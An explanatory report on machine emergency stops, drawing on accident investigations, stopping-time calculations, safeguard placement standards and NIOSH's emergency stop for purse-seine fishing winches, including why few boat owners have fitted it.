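*Machine Operator Dies After Becoming Caught in a Shirt Pressing Machine* (2003), a report by NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, describes a 2002 accident at a Massachusetts dry cleaner. A worker reached into an opening in the machine's table and became stuck. When the pressing cycle ended, the padded form that holds the shirt moved back automatically and crushed her chest and neck against the machine. Her colleagues pressed every control they could find, but the machine had no proper emergency stop.

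Her colleagues pressed the foot pedal and the hand buttons, including a red cancel button. But the form could not return fully to its starting position, so the machine did not release the air pressure pushing the form against her. Police could not move the form with a crowbar, and she died of asphyxia. A valve behind the machine would have released the air, but her colleagues did not know about it. The manufacturer had last trained the staff nine years earlier. NIOSH concludes that an emergency stop that also released the air pressure would have reduced her injuries.

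### Missing, altered and confusing stops

Some machines have no emergency stop where people need one. Machine Design's *Machine without e-stops, interlocks injures worker* (2011) describes a bag-stapling machine at a poultry plant that trapped a worker's arm. In Machine Design's *Lockout/Tagout and Emergency Stops Missing in Grain-Conveyor Injury*, a colleague was present but had no stop near the end of the conveyor where the accident happened. EC&M's *Industrial Shortcuts Risk Worker's Safety* describes an accident in which the main switch was hard to reach and the supplier had wired it incorrectly. A worker had to use a screwdriver to press a small OFF button while the machine crushed a colleague's hand.

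People also disable stops that once worked. The engineer Ramirez investigated an accident on a drilling rig with an emergency switch on each side of the drill. Pushing a switch's long wand in any direction would have stopped the drill in less than one turn, but someone had cut off the wands, and nobody established why. The motive was obvious on the Quebec printing press with the stiffened safety bar, because the original spring kept interrupting production.

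A working stop does not help if the worker presses the wrong button. OSHA's *Employee's fingers amputated in die machine* describes a 1993 accident in which a worker reached into a machine with his right hand to free some material and tried to press the emergency stop with his left to keep the machine from starting. He instead pressed the jog button, which makes a machine move for as long as someone holds it, and lost four fingers.

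A stop can also work as designed and still put someone in danger. WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workplace safety agency, investigated an accident in which a man leaned into a shirt-collar press and accidentally triggered either a safety bar or the emergency stop. The press moved to its neutral position, trapping his upper body in a 2.5-centimetre gap. The shop's owner had to reset and restart the press to free him.

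Restarting a machine after an emergency stop can be dangerous. McPherson's *Forensic Engineering Investigation of a Machine Guarding-Related Injury* describes a tube-bending machine whose operator accidentally pressed the emergency stop partway through a bend. The operator moved the machine back to its starting position, which dislodged the tube. As he tried to put the tube back, the clamps closed unexpectedly and cut off part of his hand.

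The machine was supposed to start only while the operator held down a button with each hand. But the manufacturer had connected this protection to an ordinary programmable controller instead of directly to the circuit that moved the clamps, and an error in the controller's program could start the machine anyway. The emergency stop had worked. Designers therefore need to check both whether the machine halts and what happens after someone presses the stop at an awkward moment.

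### Reliable buttons and unreliable stops

Manufacturers can make an emergency stop button extremely reliable. To estimate its reliability, they press sample buttons over and over until 10% have failed dangerously, meaning that pressing them would no longer stop a machine. A standard formula converts the result into years:

**average time to a dangerous failure = presses until 10% fail ÷ (0.1 × presses per year)**

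For example, if 10% of the buttons fail within 100,000 presses and workers press each button 50 times a year, the average time to a dangerous failure is 20,000 years. A factory with 1,000 of these buttons would average one such failure every 20 years.

This calculation covers only wear from pressing. It leaves out corrosion, loose contacts and wiring mistakes, as well as everything people do to a stop after they buy it. It also says nothing about machines without a stop. Workers need to know the stop's availability, which is the chance that the machine in front of them has a stop that would halt the dangerous movement:

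**availability = chance that the machine has a stop × chance that the stop is correctly connected and intact × chance that its components work**

In an invented example, 95% of machines have an emergency stop, 97% of those stops are correctly connected and intact, and the components work 99.99% of the time. The chance that a machine has a working stop is then about 92%. Components that never failed would raise it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, while fitting stops to the remaining machines would raise it by almost five points. A manufacturer's reliability figure can therefore be correct but of little use for judging a particular factory.

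Regular testing matters because a faulty emergency stop can go unnoticed for years. If a stop contact has welded shut, the machine runs normally until someone needs to stop it in an emergency.

Suppose a stop develops a hidden fault once every 20 years on average. If the factory tests it every month and repairs any fault immediately, the stop will be out of order about 0.2% of the time. With a yearly test, this rises to about 2.5%. If nobody ever tests it, the stop has a 39% chance of being out of order after ten years.

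According to J. J. Keller, OSHA has no specific rule requiring American employers to inspect or test emergency stops, but it has penalised employers whose stops did not work properly for breaching their general duty to keep workers safe.

A test can also miss a fault that appears only occasionally. EC&M's *The Case of the Machine that Malfunctioned* (2005) describes such a fault in the jog button of a machine that flattened sheet metal. Releasing the button should have stopped the rollers, but this depended on one switch opening before another closed. The switches usually operated in that order, but when they did not, the machine switched to continuous running.

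One day the rollers ran on while an operator was feeding in metal, crushing his right hand up to the wrist. He could not reach the emergency stop with his left hand, so he kicked it, and the rollers stopped. The electrical contractor and the plant's staff had chosen the button's position together, but nobody on the contractor's team had formal training in designing machine safety systems. The operator later testified that the rollers had run on once before, and that a supervisor had reportedly checked everything and found nothing wrong.

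## How fast machines injure and how long they take to stop

A machine takes time to come to rest after a person presses a working emergency stop. On many common machines, response time and run-down time together are several times longer than the time it takes to cause injury, however alert the person is.

### Time to harm and time to stop

The table below compares these times for six machines, including a robot at two speeds. It assumes a response time of 0.75 seconds for every machine. Iowa State University Extension (2017), which advises farmers on safety, estimates that an average person responds within 0.75 to 1 second. A busy worker would usually take longer than Fukaya's volunteers, who had no other task and took 0.72 seconds when they had to move a hand to the button.

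Values marked † are assumptions. In the table, the saw and the drive shaft are assumed to stop instantly, which favours the emergency stop.

| Machine | Time to harm | Response + run-down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table saw | 3.5 mm ÷ 1 m/s = 0.0035 s | 0.75 + 0† = 0.75 s | 0.75 s too late |
| Tractor drive shaft | 0.3 m† ÷ 2.2 m/s = 0.14 s | 0.75 + 0† = 0.75 s | 0.61 s too late |
| Power press | half† of a 0.5 s cycle = 0.25 s | 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95 s | 0.70 s too late |
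| Small robot, full speed | 0.3 m† ÷ 1 m/s = 0.30 s | 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 s | 0.85 s too late |
| Rubber mill rollers | 0.3 m† ÷ 0.51 m/s = 0.59 s | 0.75 + 1.80 = 2.55 s | 1.96 s too late |
| Small robot, teaching speed | 0.3 m† ÷ 0.25 m/s = 1.20 s | 0.75 + 0.40† = 1.15 s | 0.05 s to spare |
| Slow conveyor | 1 m† ÷ 0.5 m/s† = 2.00 s | 0.75 + 1.00† = 1.75 s | 0.25 s to spare |

The saw figures come from *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed requiring saws to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approaches the blade at 1 metre per second. The table counts any deeper cut as harm. The press figures come from a worked example in Etherton's *Safety-related Machine Controls for Maintenance Risk Reduction*, and the time to harm assumes that the worker's hand is already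 between the dies when the stroke begins.

The robot is a small arm built to work near people. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) takes the robot's speed from the manufacturer's data sheet and its 0.4-second stopping time from the manual. The teaching speed is the old limit of 25 centimetres per second that Helander and colleagues called arbitrary. Large industrial robots can move several times faster than this one.

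The inequality is a little too strict, because a machine that slows evenly covers only half the distance that it would have covered at full speed. The longest response that still prevents contact is therefore:

**longest useful response = time to harm − ½ × run-down time**

The slow conveyor leaves a person 1.5 seconds to respond, and the robot at teaching speed leaves 1 second. An average person would respond in time in both cases, but someone who took 1.42 seconds, the Japanese researchers' allowance for slow responses, would be too slow for the robot at teaching speed. At full speed, the robot leaves 0.1 seconds, which is less than any average response time in the laboratory experiments.

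The conveyor result depends heavily on its assumed speed, and the coal conveyor at Taean reportedly ran ten times as fast.

### Drive shafts and rollers

A tractor's drive shaft, or power take-off, carries engine power to equipment such as balers and grain augers. Hallman, in *Power Take-Off Safety*, calculates that a shaft three inches across, turning at its standard speed of 540 revolutions per minute, can wind in 1.1 feet (34 centimetres) of material in 0.15 seconds and 3.5 feet (just over a metre) in half a second. By the time an average person responds, it has wound in about 1.6 metres. Some tractors drive the shaft at 1,000 revolutions per minute, which almost halves the time available.

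These distances apply only if the clothing neither slips nor tears. Hallman writes that a shaft sometimes rips the clothes off completely and leaves the person with only bruises and friction burns.

Running the shaft more slowly gives only limited protection. According to Penn State Extension's *Power Take-Off (PTO) Safety*, many entanglements happen at half or a quarter of the recommended speed. At the slower of these speeds, the shaft would still wind in 30 centimetres in 0.56 seconds. Penn State Extension also describes a teenager who was helping her family load corn when a shaft caught her jacket sleeve. The shaft tore her arm from its socket before anyone could turn off the tractor.

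The rubber mill is slower than the shaft but takes much longer to stop. The US federal rule *Mills and calenders in the rubber and plastics industries* (eCFR) limits how far the rollers may travel after someone operates the stop. The limit in inches is 1.5% of the roller speed in feet per minute, so rollers moving at 100 feet per minute could apparently travel only 1.5 inches. But in a 1975 letter reproduced in OSHA's *Trip and Emergency Switches on Mills and Calenders* (2021), the agency calculates 1.5 feet, or 18 inches. The Rubber Manufacturers Association's *Safety Specifications for Mills and Calenders in the Rubber Industry* (2017) also give the limit in centimetres, which agrees with OSHA's figure.

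The rollers would cover 18 inches (46 centimetres) in 0.9 seconds at full speed, or in 1.8 seconds if they slowed evenly to a stop. On a mill that only just meets the limit, even an instant press would come too late for a hand 30 centimetres from the point where the rollers meet.

The limit grows with speed. At 200 feet per minute it is 91 centimetres, which is longer than an arm. The standard puts the body bar only about 51 centimetres from the roller, so outstretched arms can reach the roller.

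The 1.8 seconds is a legal upper limit, not a typical stopping time, and a mill with good brakes can stop much sooner. The Rubber Manufacturers Association describes its requirements as minimum criteria and writes that many mills could be far safer.

### Why machines keep moving

Machines take time to stop mainly because of their momentum. With a constant braking force, doubling a machine's speed doubles its stopping time and quadruples its stopping distance. A speaker quoted in SOE's *Safety first* warns that factory managers often suggest raising the line speed without considering that the machine may then take longer to stop. A faster line also leaves people less time to react.

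Brakes also take time to act. In Etherton's press, the controller takes 0.01 seconds to process the stop signal. An air valve then closes and lets out its air, a clutch disconnects the drive, and a friction brake stops the crankshaft. These three steps take 0.2 seconds in total. A worn brake takes longer, so some presses have a monitor that measures the overrun and prevents another cycle if it exceeds a limit.

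Stopping time can also vary on a single machine. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, part of a robot manual, gives separate curves for different speeds and loads and accounts for the arm's extension. A robot that stops in time when empty may stop too late when carrying a heavy part.

Stored pressure and gravity can keep a machine moving after someone has cut the electricity. Compressed air kept the shirt press in Massachusetts pushing against the worker. Iowa State University Extension notes that equipment propped up 9 feet high would hit the ground in 0.75 seconds if it fell, about as long as a person takes to respond. Stopping a falling part takes a brake or a mechanical support that holds without power.

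### The Swedish study of 76 accidents

Movement that continues after a stop has injured people even where the stop was automatic. Backström and Döös (2000), in *Problems with machine safeguards in automated installations*, studied 76 accidents at 21 Swedish manufacturing sites between 1988 and 1990. As *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* summarises their results, the accidents revealed four problems:

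- The machine had few safeguards or none.
- Someone had removed, bypassed or disconnected the safeguard.
- The safeguard did not stop all movement in the danger zone, because of stored energy or momentum.
- The safeguard did not protect people in every situation, for example when they had to work on the machine with the power on.

The study shows that run-down can make a safeguard ineffective, but not how often, because it doesn't give a count for each problem. The safeguards included interlocks, two-hand controls and sensors. Run-down is even more dangerous after an emergency stop because it starts later.

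Automated machines also tend to injure people who are already very close to them. The International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety cites another Swedish study, of 177 accidents, in which part of a machine started unexpectedly in 84% of cases. Often a worker frees a stuck part, a sensor detects that the part is in position, and the machine resumes its program. A machine part moving at only 25 centimetres per second would reach a hand 5 centimetres away in 0.2 seconds. A worker who believes the machine has stopped is also unlikely to be ready to press an emergency stop.

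Backström's thesis, *Accident risk and safety protection in automated production* (1996), gives three conditions for a machine to injure someone: the person must be in the zone where the machine moves, the machine must be moving, and no safety device may be keeping the person out or stopping the machine. An emergency stop can end the movement but cannot keep the person out of the zone.

### How engineers place a light curtain

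Engineers allow for run-down time by placing sensors far enough from the danger. The current version of the relevant standard, ISO 13855, dates from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, explains its formula:

**S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z**

S is the distance between the sensor and the danger. K is how fast a person approaches, which the standard sets at 2 metres per second for a hand or arm and 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. Engineers may use 1.6 for hands if the calculated distance is 0.5 metres or more. T is the time from when the sensor detects the person to when the machine stops moving.

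The other two terms are allowances. D_DS covers how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers problems such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. Engineers who measure T must use the longest of ten measurements, not the average. ISO's formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall toward the machine.

Etherton works through an example for a light curtain on his press, using an American formula of the same form. These are the times he adds:

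| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the hand | 0.030 s |
| The controller processes the signal | 0.010 s |
| The valve, clutch and brake stop the press | 0.200 s |
| Allowance for a slower stop | 0.025 s |
| Total | 0.265 s |

At 1.6 metres per second, a hand travels 42 centimetres in 0.265 seconds. Etherton adds 6 centimetres because fingers can pass between the beams before the light curtain detects them. The curtain must therefore be 49 centimetres from the dies, allowing for rounding.

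If a person with an emergency stop replaced the light curtain, the 0.03 seconds for detection would become 0.75 seconds for the response, and the total would rise to 0.985 seconds. The person would have to start responding while the hand was still 1.6 metres from the dies. With the slower response of 1.42 seconds, the distance would be 2.7 metres, which is too far away for anyone to feed a press by hand.

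Even these distances are too optimistic, because some responses would be even slower. Workers usually reach into the press on purpose, to remove a part or straighten a sheet of metal, and see nothing alarming until the press begins to close.

The result also depends on the assumed speed of the hand. Etherton reports that people whose hands are already moving can reach 2.5 metres per second. At that speed, the curtain would have to be 74 centimetres away, about 50% farther. An error in the assumed speed affects both calculations, but its effect grows with the total time, so it would be much larger for the person than for the curtain.

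Engineers use the same reasoning for two-hand controls, which require the operator to hold down a button with each hand during the dangerous part of the stroke. Letting go of either button stops the press, and the buttons are far enough away that a hand cannot reach the dies before the press stops. The operator does not have to recognise a danger for this to work.

### Automatic stops compared with human ones

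Amaya-Mejía and colleagues tested an automatic stop that uses a camera above the small robot. Software estimates people's positions from the image and stops the robot if anyone comes within 80 centimetres of its base. The researchers calculated this distance from ISO's walking speed, the system's reaction time of 0.028 seconds, the manual's stopping time of 0.4 seconds and the robot's own movement. If the stop relied on a person responding in 0.75 seconds, the same calculation would give 2.3 metres.

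In the tests, the robot stopped in an average of 0.064 seconds with one person nearby and 0.076 seconds with two, about a tenth of the time a person needs just to respond. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues explain that their system keeps the power on and uses the motors to hold the arm in place, whereas the 0.4 seconds in the manual applies to a robot whose power has been cut. The load and speed may also have differed, so the comparison does not show exactly how much time powered braking saves.

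They conclude that their system guarantees the robot will stop before a collision, but their data do not support this. In the worst case they consider, a person would reach the robot in 0.086 seconds, only 0.01 seconds more than the average stopping time with two people, and some stops may well have taken longer than average. The measurement also started only when the system sent the person's position to the robot, so it leaves out the time needed to take and analyse the picture. Although an automatic stop can be much faster than one made by a person, in a test video the system correctly identified only 91.5% of the cases in which someone was in the high-risk zone.

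Saws that detect skin are faster still. According to CPSC, SawStop, sold in the United States since 2004, senses the body electrically and stops the blade with a mechanical brake. *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025), from the National Consumers League, which favours requiring such systems, gives a stopping time of under 5 milliseconds. A person's response alone takes at least 150 times as long.

A finger moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, which is more than the 3.5-millimetre limit in CPSC's proposal. To meet that limit at this speed, a saw must stop cutting within about 3.5 milliseconds of contact. *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2015), by the American product-testing company UL, therefore treats both hand speed and depth of cut as critical measures.

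A system that triggers when skin touches the blade can only limit the injury, ideally to a small cut. CPSC also describes a system from the manufacturer Felder that uses an electrical field to detect a hand before it touches the blade, and pulls the blade below the table within milliseconds.

These saws address a danger that better guards do not seem to have reduced much. CPSC estimates that American emergency departments treated 26,500 blade-contact injuries from table saws in 2017, about 11% of them amputations. It found no clear drop in injuries between 2010 and 2018, although a voluntary standard had required an improved type of guard on new saws since 2010. Guards help only if people leave them on, and many older saws were still in use.

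### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a humanoid robot may not make it safe, because it needs power to stay upright. If someone cuts the power while it is walking, it falls, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. The comparisons so far leave out this risk because they treat a machine as safe once it has stopped.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined this problem with a humanoid that picks up and puts down small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The setup has an emergency stop and a light curtain across the open side. Both send the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand still, but neither cuts its power.

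The researchers, who work at Siemens, added up the delays from the light curtain to a standing robot:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 0.011 s |
| The safety controller reads and processes the signal | 0.019–0.050 s |
| The signal travels to the robot | usually 0.030–0.039 s, at most 0.192 s |
| The robot receives the signal | 0.005–0.020 s |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

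Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual wireless delay. With the longest permitted delay, the steps add up to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.3 seconds, and the robot may be walking toward them. Although the light curtain is very fast, the slow stop still requires a distance greater than the width of the work area.

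If a person had to press the emergency stop instead of relying on the curtain, their response alone would add about 0.75 seconds. The stop would take nearly 2 seconds even with the shorter wireless delay.

Braking too hard can throw a walking robot off balance, so its designers have to find the fastest stop that does not make it fall. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first.

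Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, in which the emergency stop cuts the power through two switches. The chain from button to switches has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. They could not calculate a comparable figure for the humanoid, because its safe stop depends on balancing software whose failure rate nobody has established. The software must also keep working after the stop, because the motionless robot can still fall if the software crashes while someone is approaching.

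Ding and colleagues interrupted the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, to check that it would stop if it lost the signal. It came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. Ding and colleagues have not yet published measurements of the robot's stopping distance or reliability.

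## Fishing winches: a hazard slow enough to stop by hand

The deck winch on a purse-seine fishing boat usually takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to turn once and can stop almost immediately, so people have a better chance of stopping it by hand than they have with a saw or a drive shaft. The US research institute NIOSH designed an emergency stop for this winch that a trapped person can reach. NIOSH's engineers explained their reasoning in unusual detail, but there is much less evidence on how many injuries the stop has prevented.

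### How the winch catches people

A purse seine is a large net that a boat sets in a circle around a school of fish. A rope called the purse line runs through rings along the bottom of the net, and pulling it closes the net like a drawstring bag. To pull the line, a crew member wraps it around the rotating drum of a winch in the middle of the deck and coils it as it comes off.

*Reducing Commercial Fishing Deck Hazards with Engineering Solutions for Winch Design* (Lincoln, Lucas and colleagues, 2008) describes how someone who loses their balance or reaches across the winch can get caught between the line and the drum. The winch produces up to 1,000 foot-pounds of torque. With a drum 20 centimetres across (an assumed size), that is a pull of about 1.4 tonnes, so nobody can break free by strength alone. The controls are usually on a wall 1.5 to 1.8 metres away, out of the trapped person's reach.

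Three skippers died this way in Alaska within nine years. In 1995, a 24-year-old skipper reached over the winch to clear a loose line, and the moving purse line caught his sleeve. *Commercial Fishing Vessel Skipper Dies After Being Pulled Into a Deck Winch* (Bledsoe, 1995) reports that the winch carried him through about one turn before his head struck the deck, killing him.

In 2002, a winch caught another captain's sleeve. Two crew members ran from the stern to the controls, but he went around the drum three times before the winch stopped, and he died the next day. In 2003, the third captain was working alone, as were some of the shrimp fishermen who died in winches. His wife reported him overdue several days later, and searchers found his body wrapped around the drum.

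Injury figures also showed that deck work needed attention. In Alaska, 798 fishermen went to hospital with severe non-fatal injuries between 1991 and 2002, an annual rate of 410 per 100,000 full-time workers. In 23% of cases, the fisherman was entangled in or struck by lines or gear, or trapped by a winch, pulley or other deck machine. *Development of an Emergency Stop System for a Hydraulic Deck Winch* (McKibbin and Woodward, 2006) adds that machinery caused 54% of the 41 amputations that required hospital treatment.

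None of these figures covers the purse-seine winch alone. NIOSH chose that winch because fishermen in group discussions named it the most dangerous equipment on deck, according to the agency's *Engineering Solutions for Winch Design*.

### Why NIOSH chose a button

Safety engineers would normally start with a guard, but on a purse seiner, lines reach the winch from almost any direction, sometimes from two at once, so a fixed barrier would get in the way. Fish and coils of line would set off a pressure mat, and rain and sea spray would interfere with a light curtain.

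Bledsoe had recommended a dead-man pedal, which would stop the winch as soon as the operator's foot came off it. But after talking to boat owners, fishermen and winch manufacturers, the NIOSH team concluded that such controls were impractical on a working deck. They wanted a stop that would leave the rudder and anchor winch working and, most importantly, that the trapped person could operate in time.

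Removing the winch would be safer still. According to Lincoln and colleagues, boats in the European Union do not use this type, and some American operators have stopped using it.

The button is on one of the winch's horns (the fixed arms that guide the lines), where a right-handed person hauling from the usual side can hit it. The engineers used a waterproof button from a pedestrian crossing because it could withstand hard blows. They set it in a tapered steel ring so that lines would slide over the button without pressing it.

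A pump turns the winch by pushing oil through its motor. Pressing the button closes an electrically controlled valve, which blocks the oil on both sides of the motor and locks the drum almost instantly. If the motor's seals have worn, a heavy pull may still turn the drum backwards. Lincoln and colleagues suggest that this could help unwind the trapped person.

The first version needed electricity to close the valve, so that a power failure would not interrupt fishing. But a broken wire could also keep the button from stopping the winch. NIOSH later reversed the design, so the winch now stops if the valve loses power.

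The engineers also moved the reset away from the emergency button, to the wall beside the handle that starts the winch. The handle stays in the running position until someone moves it, so resetting the stop too early could make the drum turn again with a person still caught in it. A person using the reset on the wall is clear of the drum and can check both the handle and the winch. Pressing the emergency button a second time does not reset the system.

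This differs from the Japanese rule that people must reset a stop where someone triggered it, but it is also meant to make them check before restarting. It still relies on them to check properly. In the design that Lincoln and colleagues describe, a careless reset can restart the drum, which ISO's standard does not allow.

### Half a turn in half a second

Because the valve closes so quickly, how far the drum turns depends mainly on how soon someone presses the button:

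**degrees turned = 6 × turns per minute × response time in seconds**

Lincoln and colleagues give a typical working speed of 40 to 60 turns a minute and assume a response time of less than 0.5 seconds. Even at the higher speed, the drum would turn less than half a turn in that time (6 × 60 × 0.5 = 180 degrees). They consider this short enough to limit serious injury but cite no injury data to support this.

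The table shows how much further the drum turns if the response takes longer.

| Response time | Drum at 40 turns a minute | Drum at 60 turns a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 120° | 180° |
| 0.75 s | 180° | 270° |
| 1 s | 240° | 360° |
| 1.5 s | 360° | 540° |

During a 1-second response, the faster drum makes a full turn, about as far as the winch carried the skipper who died in 1995. A full turn of the assumed 20-centimetre drum winds in 63 centimetres of line or clothing, and half a turn winds in 31 centimetres.

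Half a second is optimistic, since Fukaya's volunteers averaged 0.72 to 0.92 seconds when they had to move a hand to the button. In that time, the faster drum turns about 260 to 330 degrees. A fisherman on a moving deck may be slower, particularly if the winch has caught the hand nearest the button. But a pull on the sleeve is hard to overlook, and a loose sleeve may give the person a little time before the drum reaches the arm.

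Even a slow press could make a large difference compared with running to the old controls. At the usual speed, the three turns in the 2002 accident would have taken 3 to 4.5 seconds. Pressing a button after 1 second would have stopped the drum after two-thirds of a turn to one full turn. (A tractor's drive shaft would make nine turns in that second.)

### The evidence that it helps

The sea trials showed that the stop worked mechanically and that crews liked it. The first boat used it for five months in 2005 without a malfunction, and NIOSH later installed it on two more. However, NIOSH's fact sheet *Reducing Deck Hazards on Commercial Fishing Vessels* reports no emergencies or winch entanglements on any of the three boats during the 2005–2007 trials. It also claims that the button "can eliminate capstan winch entanglements", but the button can only stop the winch after an entanglement has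 begun.

The best evidence from a real emergency is a first-hand account in a NIOSH video, *Fishing Safety Success Story* (2018). Crowley's *Almost accidents fishermen share safety stories in NIOSH videos* describes the incident, which happened on the Norisle, an Alaskan salmon boat. As a crew member walked over the purse line, it suddenly tightened and threw him head first onto the winch. The person operating the hydraulics did not see it, but Pat Glaab, who was standing by the rail, did and hit the emergency stop. The crew freed the man and went back to work.

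Glaab said he had wondered whether installing the stop was a good idea, but concluded that it had prevented "a terrible thing". The stop probably did help, because the person at the ordinary controls didn't know there was an emergency, but nobody can know how badly the winch would have injured the man without it. NIOSH chose this story for a safety video because it ended well, so the story isn't evidence of how often the stop succeeds.

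NIOSH designed the button for the person caught in the winch, but on the Norisle a colleague pressed it. A button on the winch can also save a colleague the time needed to reach the controls or alert the operator.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of injury rates before and after boats installed the stop, or between boats with and without it. The closest evidence is *Workplace Injuries Caused by Commercial Fishing Winches*, in which Victoroff, Case and colleagues found 125 winch injuries in Alaska between January 2000 and November 2020 in claims to a state fund that helps pay for fishermen's medical treatment.

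Deck winches on purse seiners caused 34 of these injuries, 19 of them after the stop went on sale. If sales began at the start of 2008, the average fell from about 1.9 injuries a year to 1.5, a drop of roughly 20%. This could easily be chance, or the number of boats fishing may have changed. The emergency stop probably doesn't explain the drop, because so few boats had one. If 4% of boats had a stop that prevented every winch injury aboard, and those boats were otherwise typical, injuries would fall by only 4%.

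The claims do not show whether any of the winches had an emergency stop. They also exclude many injuries, because the fund pays only after other insurance, and they would exclude a rescue that left the person unhurt.

Injuries are too rare for the sea trials to have measured a benefit. Thirty-four injuries in nearly 21 years is about 1.6 a year, or roughly one per 900 boats each year in a fleet of about 1,500. At that rate, three boats fishing for three seasons would have an average of about 0.01 injuries between them, even without a stop. The true risk is higher, because the claims are incomplete and the fleet figure includes boats outside Alaska. But even if it were ten times as high, the most likely result would still be no injuries.

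The benefit is also limited because most of the 125 injuries did not involve purse-seine deck winches. Anchor winches alone caused 58. Half of the 125 injuries involved fingers, which a tight line may crush before anyone can press a button.

### Why few boats have one

The emergency stop has been on sale since 2007, but few boat owners have bought it. In a 2017 survey of hundreds of boats at Kodiak, Alaska, NIOSH found it on about 2% of the purse seiners. In 2018, Anchorage Daily News' *Why aren't more fishermen using this lifesaving device?* reported that 50 to 60 were in use in a fleet of about 1,500 boats in Alaska and the Northwest, or 3% to 4%. NIOSH's *Safety Guidelines* is misleading when it says the salmon seine fleet "has adopted" the stop.

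Reports also differ on whether new winches come with the stop. According to the Anchorage Daily News, all three major manufacturers in the Northwest included it as standard. But Desroches (2018) reported from a Kodiak trade show that one manufacturer, Kolstrand, sold it as an option, and that a company representative said it had not become popular. Even as a standard feature, the stop would spread only as fast as owners replaced their winches or boats.

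Victoroff and Teske (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Adoption of Winch Safety Equipment*, investigated why owners were reluctant. Between 2019 and 2021 they interviewed 19 people, mostly captains or boat owners. Ten were from the purse-seine fishery and nine from the southern shrimp fishery. The purse-seine interviews covered the emergency stop, while the shrimp interviews covered guards and a different kind of stop.

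Ignorance of the danger was not the main problem. Seventeen of the 19 considered the winch a major hazard, and eight mentioned someone they knew whom a winch had badly injured or killed. The main reasons for not buying safety equipment were more practical:

- **Cost.** Twelve of the 19 discussed cost as a barrier. Adding the emergency stop to an existing winch cost around $3,800 in 2018. One fisherman considered $2,000 to $3,000 reasonable but said that at $4,000 to $6,000 he could put the money toward refrigeration instead.
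- **Difficult installation.** The stop needs new hydraulic pipes, wiring through a wall and somewhere to mount the valve. One owner had expected a single box and found parts "all over the boat".
- **Other safety needs.** Owners also have to pay for life rafts, survival suits and repairs to rigging. The Coast Guard checks some of this equipment, but it does not require the emergency stop.
- **Confidence in existing precautions.** Many captains let only experienced crew operate the winch, or operated it themselves.

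Some purse-seine fishermen also doubted that a trapped person could press the button in time. One knew a man whom the winch had grabbed from behind, and wasn't sure the man could have reached around to the button. Another said a winch with the stop would be "slightly more safe. But still dangerous". The timing calculation supports their doubts, because the winch can make a full turn during a response of 1 second.

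Both of these fishermen eventually installed the stop, one after his wife told him to buy it and the other after he won a kit in a raffle and someone offered to pay for the installation.

A rebate covering part of the cost had not persuaded some other owners, but an administrator of the rebate programme said that two owners it subsidised went ahead with installation immediately. Victoroff and Teske suggest a programme like the American one for tractor rollbars, which pays about 70% of the cost of buying and installing them. A fisherman at the 2018 trade show suggested that insurers could offer discounts to boats with the stop, according to Fishermen's News.

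The interviews explain some owners' decisions but cannot show how common each reason is across the fleet. Victoroff and Teske found participants partly through professional contacts, and some participants had tested NIOSH equipment. Victoroff and Teske acknowledge that people with personal experience of winch injuries may also view safety equipment more favourably than other fishermen.

### What made this winch suitable

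An emergency stop suits the purse-seine winch because the winch turns fairly slowly, its hydraulic motor can lock quickly, and people work close enough to the drum to reach a button on the winch. Crews sometimes hit the button by accident with a hand or elbow, but they can reset it quickly. Because a needless stop causes little disruption, they have less reason to hesitate to press it than a factory worker who might spoil a batch.

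The crew on the first test boat also used the button routinely, especially when the purse line crossed over itself on the drum. McKibbin and Woodward point out that each use tests the system and makes reaching for the button a habit. Regular practice might help people respond faster in an emergency, although the trials did not measure this.

Other winches may not share these advantages. Lincoln, Woodward and colleagues (2016) explain in *Preventing fatal winch entanglements in the US southern shrimp fleet* that the engine drives the main winches on most southern shrimp boats through a mechanical linkage. These winches have no hydraulic motor that a valve could lock, so NIOSH designed guards for them instead.

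Shrimp boats also have a smaller electric winch for a net that samples the catch. NIOSH tested a long switch, mounted on this winch's frame, that a trapped person can bump to cut the power. The switch does not brake the drum, which can keep turning under its own momentum, so the engineers call it an auxiliary stop instead of an emergency stop. Some of the switches failed intermittently during testing.

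McKibbin and Woodward suggest that the purse-seine stop might also be used on other types of winches and on crab bait choppers, but they recommend first studying how those machines injure people. A bait chopper could be a poor candidate if its blades injure someone at first contact.

Anchor winches may be a more promising use for the stop, since Victoroff and colleagues write that it could in theory work on any hydraulic winch. But NIOSH did not design it mainly for anchor winches, and the published trials did not test it on them. Victoroff and colleagues also suggest rods to guide the anchor chain, which could keep hands away from the winch.

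## Maintenance, cleaning and clearing jams

Fishermen can stop a purse-seine winch by hand partly because they stand beside a drum they know is turning. When people clean, repair or unjam a factory machine, they often have an arm or their whole body inside it while it is stopped, and the danger is that it will start.

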